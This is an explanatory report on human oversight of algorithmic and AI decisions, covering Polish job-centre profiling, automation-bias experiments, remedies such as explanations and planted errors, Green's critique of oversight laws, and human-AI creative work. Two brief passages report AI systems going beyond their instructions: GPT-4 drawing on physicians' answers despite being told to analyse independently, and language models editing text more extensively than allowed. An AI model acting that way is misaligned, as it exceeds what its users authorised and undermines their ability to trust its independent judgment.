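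### Polish job centres: when staff almost never override

Staff at Poland's public job centres made the final decision on how to classify unemployed people, but they almost always accepted a computer system's result. From 2014, the system sorted people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, it used 24 pieces of information, eight from a person's registration and the rest from an interview at the job centre. Staff had to fit each interview answer into a fixed list, such as 22 options for the main obstacle to a person's return to work.

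The largest group, about two thirds of the unemployed, could apply for many kinds of support. About 30% were in the group for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres had little to offer them. Someone put in the wrong group could therefore lose access to training or a subsidised job.

Staff changed the computer's result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited by AlgorithmWatch. Other figures are higher but still below 4%. If the system had put 10% of people in the wrong group, staff who changed 1% of results would have corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes, even if every change had been correct.

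The low override rate is better evidence of pressure on staff than of automation bias, because many staff had a low opinion of the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres described the profiling as useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted to change it. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They also had to justify changing the system's result, but not accepting it.

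The official count of overrides also leaves out some of the discretion that staff used. Caseworkers sometimes chose questionnaire answers so that the computer would recommend the group they wanted. The record then showed an accepted recommendation, although the caseworker had in effect made the decision.

It is unclear what would have counted as an error. The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to put set proportions of people into each group, rather than to estimate each person's chance of finding work. Polish caseworkers therefore had no fact to check the result against, whereas a judge who doubts a risk score can at least consider whether the defendant is likely to return to court.

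Public institutions eventually caught faults in the profiling system that individual reviewers had not. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, partly because it scored women differently from men. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified in law which personal data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

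### What reviewers have to work with

*Human oversight* can mean very different working conditions. *How Context Matters*, a study of frontline staff in the Polish system, argues that researchers have concentrated on the limits of human thinking and neglected the circumstances in which people review a machine's output. Four of these circumstances vary a great deal between the settings:

| Reviewers | Information the machine lacks | Time | Authority to override | Feedback on decisions |
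|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians using CORA | Their own medical knowledge | Less than two minutes per question | Full | None during the study |
| Call workers in Allegheny County | The phone call, and correct records | Enough to look through the records | Yes, but the highest scores need a supervisor's approval | Possible only for families that the county investigates |
| German lenders | The applicant's circumstances | Unknown, but doubtful cases get an individual review | Wide for risk analysts, narrower for advisers | Possible only for loans that the bank grants |
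| Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment | None about the applicant | Unknown | Full | None |
| Staff in Polish job centres | A conversation with the unemployed person | Too little | Formal, but staff feared the consequences | Unknown |
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | Mostly a written report | A hearing of less than five minutes | Full | Possible only for defendants whom they release |

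Independent information seems to matter most for catching errors. The Allegheny workers could reach a sound decision without the score because they learned much of what they needed from the call and the records. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the generic AI had already taken into account everything participants knew about an applicant. They could correct its treatment of gender and nationality, but they had little chance of making a better prediction.

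But information doesn't help reviewers who can't act on it. Polish staff talked to each unemployed person, which should have revealed circumstances that didn't fit the 22 options. They rarely had time to consider what they heard, and they could get into trouble for disagreeing with the computer's recommendation.

Allegheny County contrasts with Poland, although departing from the recommendation took extra effort in both places. Call workers in Allegheny needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" investigation, yet they rejected about a third of them. One possible reason is that approval also spreads the responsibility. If the decision turned out badly, the supervisor had agreed to it beforehand, whereas a Polish caseworker might have had to defend a decision alone afterwards. Albright's theory about Kentucky's judges is similar, with the legislature sharing the blame. However,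 the Polish and Allegheny systems also differed in many other ways.

Feedback is scarce in all of these settings, and the selective labels problem limits it to some decisions. The bankers whom Züger and colleagues interviewed valued long experience, but a loan officer can learn a lot in ten years about loans that went bad and almost nothing about applicants the bank rejected who would have repaid.

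## What makes reviewers defer, and what helps them catch errors?

Reviewers defer to a machine largely because checking it takes effort and seldom reveals an error. Researchers have tried many remedies, but most change how often people follow the machine without making them much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Why reviewers defer

Divided attention is a well-studied cause of deference. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems. People monitored the automation poorly when they had several tasks at once and manual work competed for their attention. This affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't fix it. A bail judge with a few minutes to read a printout while two lawyers talk is in a similar position.

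Some of this neglect may be reasonable, given how long checking takes. Suppose a tool is right in 98% of cases and a thorough check takes ten minutes. Even a reviewer who catches every error will spend more than eight hours checking for each one. The tool may also be doing more good than harm. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare, notes that decision-support software improved overall performance in most research, but that the new errors it can introduce often go unnoticed.

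Adding a second reviewer may not help. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes flight simulations in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. This is discouraging for Judge Wingate's chambers, where a second clerk now reviews every draft. However, a clerk who checks separately may do better than a crew that works together.

Reviewers also defer more when the machine's advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below its baseline. Allegheny County's call workers could check the advice against the phone call and the family's records, which probably protected them from deferring to errors.

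But people sometimes follow an AI's errors even when they have the information to catch them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, describe their own earlier experiment with a simulated medical task that people could do well without help. The AI's errors were easy to see, but participants made mistakes they would have avoided without it. They also repeated the AI's bias when they later worked without it.

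The evidence on fear of blame is less direct. Kentucky's judges released more people after the legislature shared responsibility for the decision, and Polish caseworkers expected trouble if they overrode the computer. *Check the box!* reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias in flight simulations. So it seems to matter what people must answer for. Caseworkers who have to justify only their overrides have a reason to agree with the computer, and making them answer for every wrong decision would give them a reason to check its results.

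Long runs of correct advice may make reviewers more likely to defer. A reviewer using a tool that is 98% accurate has about a 36% chance of seeing no errors in the first 50 cases (0.98⁵⁰), and after such a run may conclude that checking is pointless. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct advice, and distinguished wrong advice from missing advice, such as a warning that never appears.

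The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also began with a run of correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says these suggestions served to establish the system's credibility. But every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show how much of the later deference they caused. Vicente and Matute cite studies that come closer to showing the effect of early performance. In some, people who saw an AI fail from the beginning followed its advice less afterwards.

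### Why reviewers override good advice

A single memorable case can lead reviewers to reject good advice. In the mid-Atlantic city, weaker judges released fewer people after seeing a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An algorithm's own mistakes can have a similar effect. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make errors often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate.

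The order of cases may also matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges sometimes commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely. If bail judges do this, a judge who has just accepted several recommendations to release might reject the next one for reasons unrelated to the defendant.

Other overrides happen because the reviewer disagrees with the tool's aim. Virginia's judges, for example, were lenient toward young people whom the tool rated as high-risk. Such an override is a mistake only if the law doesn't allow the judge's reason. Several experiments have also found that showing risk scores to judges, law students or laypeople makes them give more weight to risk compared with other considerations. A judge might therefore agree with the tool partly because it has changed what she is trying to achieve.

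Finally, some reviewers may reject advice because they want some control over it. In later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. However, forecasting for a small payment is very different from deciding whether to jail someone.

### Explanations make people agree more

Explaining the machine's advice, a popular remedy, tends to make it more persuasive whether or not it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 online participants judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with the cars' specifications. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw a written explanation, two separate assessments (one based on the photographs and one on the specifications),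 or both.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Advice and separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations led people to follow correct advice more often but had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. Showing people the separate assessments made them significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice.

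Accuracy still rose by about five points from the top row to the bottom, but nearly all of this gain would have appeared if participants had just agreed with the AI more often. If people follow the AI in an extra share *x* of cases, regardless of whether it is right, accuracy changes by

0.75*x* − 0.25*x* = 0.5*x*

Participants who saw everything followed the AI about 9 percentage points more often than those who saw only the overall advice. That extra agreement would by itself raise accuracy by about 4.6 points. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time, the same extra agreement would have lowered accuracy by about two points.

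Every group did worse than the AI would have done alone. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and fewer than a third of those overrides were right.

Showing the separate assessments was harmful when they agreed with each other, reducing the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both assessments came from the same model and the AI was no more accurate when they agreed. A judge could make a similar mistake with the PSA by treating two high scores as independent reasons for concern, even though the shoplifter's missed court date adds points to his scores for both failure to appear and new arrest.

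Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Mishra and colleagues give a similar reason for their own results, which is that their explanations showed participants how the AI had reached its advice but gave them no new evidence about the car.

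Links to sources offer such evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment with language models in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants over-relied less when answers cited sources, or when the explanations of wrong answers were visibly inconsistent. But a source helps only if the reviewer reads it critically, which the physicians who used CORA often failed to do.

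### Deciding before seeing the advice

A reviewer who has already reached a view has something to compare the advice with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt automatic acceptance. People had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, ask to see it, or wait for it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

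Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task is much closer to a bail judge's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so a busy office might soon switch them off.

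In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and it compared its own opinion with theirs. The answer-first group scored 75% on average before consulting the AI and 82% afterward. The AI-first group averaged 85%, and chance could explain the difference between the groups' final scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points.

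This study doesn't settle which order catches more errors, because the researchers planted no errors and scored only the quality of the final answers. It does show that deciding first can have a drawback. Physicians who have committed to an answer may keep it when the AI has a better one.

The order also seems to have affected the AI. The researchers told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but in the transcripts it appeared to draw on those answers in its own analysis. Similarly, if a judge types a provisional ruling into a chatbot and asks for a second opinion, the response may repeat her own view.

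### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes helps somewhat. Vicente and Matute asked participants to classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease, 60 with an AI's help and then 25 without it. The AI made the same kind of error throughout. In one experiment, some participants read that it was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The statements are equivalent, but those who read the error rate followed less of the wrong advice and picked up less of the AI's bias.

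A general warning about AI errors also reduced the bias that people picked up. In the last experiment, however, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone. When people already do a task well, it may be better to leave out a flawed AI than to warn them about it.

These results suggest an easy improvement to the warnings that Wisconsin requires after *Loomis*, which mostly list general reasons for doubt. A bail printout could give the error rate for the defendant's own score. In the New Mexico data, for example, the printout would show that about 60% of people in the highest-risk group had no new crime. Nobody has shown that this would improve judges' decisions, and it could lead them to ignore scores that deserve some weight.

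*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images with a language model's help. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was uncertain about, and answers that only implied a conclusion. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour, and that making advice harder to use can reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

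### Feedback and planted errors

In courts, feedback on past overrides could teach judges the wrong lesson. It could cover only the lenient overrides, because the court never learns how jailed people would have behaved if released. On the rough estimates for the mid-Atlantic city, about 71% of the judges' lenient overrides were right, but only about 10% of the harsh ones. Feedback would therefore show judges a success rate far above their overall rate of about 38%.

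A court could instead compare judges who have handled enough cases with the algorithm at the same release rate. There is little evidence on whether this kind of feedback works. In the laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, telling people after each case whether the machine had been right didn't make them follow it more.

Planting errors avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. It also saves time. If a tool is 98% accurate, a supervisor would need about 1,000 ordinary cases to see how a reviewer handles 20 errors, but could plant 20 in far fewer cases. Even 20 errors give only a rough measure, since a reviewer who catches ten could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. The test should also include correct advice, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

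Researchers have mostly used planted errors to measure deference, as in the trial with Pakistani physicians, so it is unclear how well planted errors reduce it. They might help by breaking up long runs of correct advice. A court would have to plant them in closed cases or correct them before they affected anyone, and reviewers may spot a wrong recommendation more easily in an old file than in a crowded courtroom.

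### Giving less advice

The machine can also flag a risk instead of recommending an action. In *Just Following AI Orders* (2022), clinicians and laypeople decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias without advice, but when a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. MIT's computer science department describes the alternative in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*. The screen showed a flag if the AI predicted a risk of violence and nothing if it predicted little risk. With flags, participants kept their original, unbiased decisions.

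This supports the advice that courts show risk scores without recommending cash bail or detention. But a flag that is easy to disregard when it is wrong may also have little effect when it is right. The wording also doesn't always matter. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, adding a recommendation to an AI's summary of the patient's information didn't significantly change decisions. The summary alone didn't significantly improve them either.

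Another option is to show advice only in cases where it is likely to help. The best rule of this kind in the Dane County data would have prevented only about one error per 100 cases. Selective advice may also change how people interpret the advice they do see, which *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines. If a tool gives no advice when its prediction is uncertain, a judge might reasonably trust the advice it does give more, but might also mistake the absence of advice for a sign that the defendant is safe.

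### Green's case against relying on oversight

With remedies this uneven, a government might doubt whether it should count on reviewers at all. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that it should not. He examined 41 laws, proposed laws, guidance documents and papers about particular risk tools, and sorted them by what they ask of the human:

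| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | A token reviewer is enough to escape the rule, and most high-stakes tools already leave the final decision to a person |
| Stresses that people keep their discretion | 14 | People tend to override in the wrong cases, and sometimes add racial bias |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines it, and neither explanations nor instructions to verify reliably help |

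In the EU, the *SCHUFA* judgment has since weakened the first of these objections.

Green mainly argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. Governments adopt algorithms expecting them to predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Green cites London police who checked live facial recognition matches and judged them correct three times as often as they were.

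Green also argues that oversight policies do harm by making bad tools look safe and shifting blame to frontline staff. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The detective faced discipline, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more responsibility than the detective who followed it.

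Better reviewers wouldn't fully answer this argument. Some critics object to police facial recognition because it expands surveillance, and that objection would still apply if reviewers caught every false match. Catching them all might even make the system harder to oppose.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it, in two stages. In the first, it writes a report on whether the tool belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, the answer depends on how trustworthy the tool is and how much the decision needs individual discretion:

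| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is not trustworthy** | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Tool is trustworthy** | The tool decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with the tool's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the tool, the agency must also show that they can oversee it and that decisions improve. Green suggests testing the arrangement with laypeople first, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and monitoring it after adoption. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. His model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's consent before using surveillance technology.

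The same tool could belong in different parts of Green's table depending on the law. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city are allowed to consider only risk, which leaves them fairly little discretion. Virginia's sentencing judges have more discretion, so a tool that predicts equally well should have a smaller role there.

### Replies to Green

Some reviewers improve on the algorithm's recommendations. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's workers overrode many of their tool's errors. In later studies, the Dane County judge made fewer false positives than following the tool's recommendations would have produced, and about one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm. These cases suggest that human oversight varies too much to be judged as simply working or failing. They don't refute the claim that people are unreliable overseers, since the other nine in ten judges did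 worse than the algorithm.

Chiodo and colleagues group failures of oversight into five kinds, only one of which lies in the reviewer. The other four are faults in the machine, the workflow and the screen design, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. They want the law to recognise that some arrangements give reviewers far more influence than others, and to stop making reviewers scapegoats for failures beyond their control.

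Green's proposal can allow for this, because an agency with a good arrangement could present evidence for it. But that evidence is hard to get before the tool is in use. Allegheny's workers were seen to catch errors only when a live system broke down, and they relied on phone calls and records that a laboratory test would probably leave out. A test on laypeople might have led the county to reject an arrangement that worked. A randomised trial in real cases, like Dane County's, gives better evidence, but it exposes people to a tool before anyone knows whether it helps. A county could limit that risk by agreeing in advance to stop using the tool if the trial finds no benefit.

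Another objection is that removing the human would leave nobody to answer for the decision. Green explicitly rejects simply removing human oversight and letting algorithms run alone, so this objection applies only to the part of his table where a trustworthy tool may decide by itself. There, he would hold the agency's leaders responsible for choosing the tool, which is fair, but they can't hear the shoplifter explain that he was in hospital and change the decision that afternoon. A person who can do that is valuable even if they rarely catch an error.

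A harder problem for Green is that he asks for proof only when an agency wants to add an algorithm. Without that proof, people keep deciding alone, and nobody has to show that they decide well. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that judges in New York could have jailed far fewer people without any increase in crime. Green replies that a government that rejects an algorithm can still choose other reforms. That is true, but those reforms would need evidence too.

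## How does research on creative industries differ?

Researchers have often studied people who write, draw or design with AI, but they usually measure how good or varied the results are rather than whether the person caught the AI's errors. They have therefore studied oversight less in creative work than in high-stakes professions, although some studies do examine how people review creative work, and some of those involve professional writers and editors.

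### Decision tasks and creation tasks

The best evidence that researchers have neglected creative work comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments produced 370 effect sizes, each comparing people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. About 85% came from decision tasks, in which people choose among given options, as a bail judge does. Only 34, or roughly 10%, came from creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image.

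The experiments measured performance in many ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale, *g*. The value of *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary.

| People with AI, compared with | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
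| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 puts the average result for people with AI at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in courts and clinics.

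The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who create something can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made a complete decision and the person then chose between them, which helps only if the person chooses well.

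Another explanation is that the result depends on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments, people identified birds more accurately than the AI (81% against 73%), and reached 90% with its help. People were much worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews (55% against 73%), and reached only 69% with its help. If the AI systems of 2020 to 2023 were weaker at creating than at classifying, that could explain some of the difference between tasks, and the advantage in creative tasks may have shrunk since. The two explanations are hard to separate with 34 results.

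Court work also includes creation tasks, such as drafting a ruling, and work in creative industries includes decision tasks, such as choosing a book cover from five options.

Newer syntheses draw on far more data. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. In 2024 the same researchers had called generative AI for creation tasks an especially promising way for people and AI together to outperform either alone. In the newer data, people with AI again did better on average than people alone (*g* = +0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work.

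Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but a reviewer who accepted everything from a better-performing AI would get the same benefit. The stricter comparison is between the combination and whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI. It slightly understates how well the combination does when the two perform about equally well alone, as they did in creation tasks, because chance will push one of their scores up and that score becomes the benchmark.

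In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found 28 suitable studies with 8,214 participants, enough that creative work with AI can no longer fairly be called neglected. AI alone was about as creative as people alone (*g* = −0.05). People with AI were more creative than people without it (*g* = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (*g* = −0.86).

### Measuring without an answer key

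In courts and medicine, researchers can judge a reviewer against a known outcome, such as a missed court date or a confirmed diagnosis, but creative work seldom has one. In an experiment in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one story implied that a character called Jackie fell off a cliff. The next participant rewrote the ending so that someone caught her, but no known outcome could show whether the first ending was an error.

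Creative researchers therefore measure other things. Some ask experts or laypeople to rate how creative or original a work is. Others use software to calculate how similar two works are. Li and colleagues also asked participants how much they had enjoyed the task and how much they felt they had contributed. As a result, the same behaviour can count as a failure in one field and a success in the other:

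| What the person does | In a decision task with a right answer | In creative work |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts good output unchanged | Success | May make many people's work alike |
| Replaces good output with something different and slightly worse | Under-reliance | May add variety |
| Leaves a false statement in place | Over-reliance | A fault in a news article, perhaps harmless in a novel |

Some researchers have studied creative review directly. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers edited AI-written text and labelled the faulty passages by type. The researchers then tested whether software could find the same passages. The labels are close to an answer key, but they reflect the taste of particular writers, and others might disagree.

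*Beemo* (2024) compares how much expert editors and language models changed machine-written text. The models edited more extensively than their instructions allowed. Like a judge's override rate, the amount of editing is a weak measure of review quality, since an editor can rewrite half an article and leave the one false sentence untouched.

### Better stories that are more alike

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which 293 people wrote short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated individual stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

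Li and colleagues looked for the best place to put a person in a story-writing process that also uses AI. Each story passed through six stages: a plan, a first draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, performed each stage. The experiment had 333 participants and produced 427 versions of stories, which 227 other people rated for creativity from 1 to 7.

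Stories by AI alone scored 5.10 on average and stories by people alone scored 4.35. The researchers measured variety as one minus the average similarity between stories on the same prompt. It was 0.19 for AI alone and 0.53 for people alone. They then gave people one kind of task and left the rest to the AI:

| What people did | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the drafts | 0.21 |
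| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.36 |
| Revised the drafts | 0.40 |

Human reviewers added almost no variety, but in this experiment they could only comment, and the AI that revised the story mostly disregarded their comments. The result therefore doesn't show that human review is useless. A judge has the final say, so is more like the people who revised the AI's draft themselves. They made large changes, often dropping or transforming parts of the plot, so the draft doesn't seem to have held them back much. However, they were told to make the story as creative as possible, whereas a judge with a sound draft has no reason to change it just to make it different.

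Revising also produced the lowest average creativity score of the four roles, 4.54, though with about 24 stories per role, the differences between roles could be due to chance. Planning gave more variety than writing the first draft and kept creativity close to that of AI alone. Li and colleagues calculated the best role for every possible weighting of variety against creativity. Reviewing was best if variety counted for less than about 20% of the total, planning if it counted for 20% to 50%, and revising if it counted for more. Data can't determine the right weight, just as they can't determine how bad a false positive is in a bail decision.

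In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) examined what happens as more people use the same AI. One task was to explain why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. One person suggested an artist erasing an illusion, another a cloud drifting across the view, and a third aliens draining the stars' energy. Three answers from the AI all involved dark matter.

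To measure variety, the researchers take the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of people use the AI, this is

D(x) = (1 − x)² D_HH + 2x(1 − x) D_HA + x² D_AA

Here D_HH is the average difference between two works made without AI, D_AA is the average for two made with it, and D_HA is the average for one of each. Each weight is the chance of picking that kind of pair.

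Suppose that two works differ by 0.6 on average if at most one of them was made with AI (D_HH and D_HA), and by 0.3 if both were (D_AA). Variety is then 0.6 when nobody uses the AI, 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.075 = 0.525 when half of people use it, and 0.3 when everyone does. The second half of users therefore reduces variety three times as much as the first half. This is because only pairs of works both made with AI are more alike, and they make up a quarter of all pairs when half of people use the AI but every pair when everyone does.

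In the experiment, people who finalised an AI draft produced better work more quickly than people working alone. Their work was more varied than unedited AI output but less varied than work by people alone. More back-and-forth between the person and the AI, and a wider mix of models and personas, helped preserve variety.

### Is design fixation a kind of automation bias?

Designers can get stuck on an example they have seen, which researchers call *design fixation*. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), 60 participants had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a chatbot. All first saw an example with 14 notable features. One group worked without help, another could search Google for images, and the third could use Midjourney, an AI image generator.

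A sketch's fixation score was the share of the 14 features that it repeated. The Midjourney group had the highest scores. It also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than the group without help. Its participants may have had fewer ideas partly because writing prompts took some of their 20 minutes.

Fixation closely resembles automation bias. In both, something a person sees early limits what they consider afterwards, and experience doesn't reliably protect them. People may even copy features that don't suit the task, which is similar to following wrong advice. But the score in this experiment counted features of an example the researchers had made, so it didn't measure how closely people followed the AI. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues also saw some participants shift their fixation from the example to Midjourney's images. That is closer to automation bias, but the score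 would include it only if the images shared the example's features.

Unlike automation bias, design fixation can do harm even when the machine's output is good. If a risk assessment tool were always right, automation bias would do no harm, because reviewers would have no errors to miss. But a designer who saw only excellent examples could still fixate on them and miss a better idea. Fixation also doesn't require a machine. A team asked to plan green transport may spend an hour on electric vehicles and never think of bicycles because a colleague mentioned electric buses first.

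*Inkspire* (2025) describes mixed evidence on whether AI makes fixation worse. It tests a tool that shows designers rougher versions of AI images, to leave more for them to work out. This approach resembles the one in the emergency-call experiment, where people's decisions stayed unbiased when the AI flagged a risk instead of recommending what to do.

### What human involvement means in law and contracts

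Copyright protection depends on what a person contributed to the work, and checking the work isn't enough. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control".

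The US Copyright Office tested a prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* reports that the AI chose the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and added a human hand that nobody had asked for. According to LexBlog, people can still gain copyright protection by using AI as an assistive tool, including human-made elements in the output, or creatively arranging or modifying what the AI produced.

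A judge in England who checks an AI-written summary and finds nothing to change has done what the courts' rules require, but an illustrator who checks an AI image just as carefully and changes nothing gains no copyright in it. The Copyright Office's test resembles the one in the EU's *SCHUFA* judgment, since both depend on what the person determined, not just on whether a person was involved. But a loan officer's independent judgment may lead to the same answer as the score, while an illustrator has to add something of their own.

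Labour agreements protect workers' jobs, pay and credit. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), a union for film and television writers, has a contract with the Hollywood studios that runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. WGA (2026) reports that more than 90% of voting members approved the contract and that it keeps all the AI protections writers won in 2023. It also requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' work to train commercial generative AI.

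*Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the guild's eastern branch (WGAE), lists the 2023 terms. Under them, AI doesn't count as a writer. Companies can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they receive is AI-generated. A company also can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee, because the contract treats that person as the screenplay's first writer. Without this rule, studios could save money by turning writers into reviewers of AI drafts.

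SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also reached a four-year agreement in 2026 that includes a principle "strongly favoring human performances", according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). Before producers use a synthetic performer in a role that a union member could play, they must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the union can seek damages in arbitration if they can't agree.

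Unlike a synthetic performer, a digital replica copies a particular actor's voice and likeness, and the actor must consent and receive payment. SAG-AFTRA's national executive director argues in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* that this considerably narrows the use of synthetics, because producers would also have to show that a synthetic adds value compared with a replica, which has nearly the same capabilities.

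The unions' terms, like the right to a human judge, don't depend on the human doing the job better. But they protect the person doing the work, while the right to a human judge protects the person affected by the decision.

### What each field could borrow

Creative workers also have errors to catch. The WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, tells them to check AI output for factual mistakes and warns that it may contain material that infringes copyright. Researchers could test how well people catch such problems by planting errors, as medical researchers have done.

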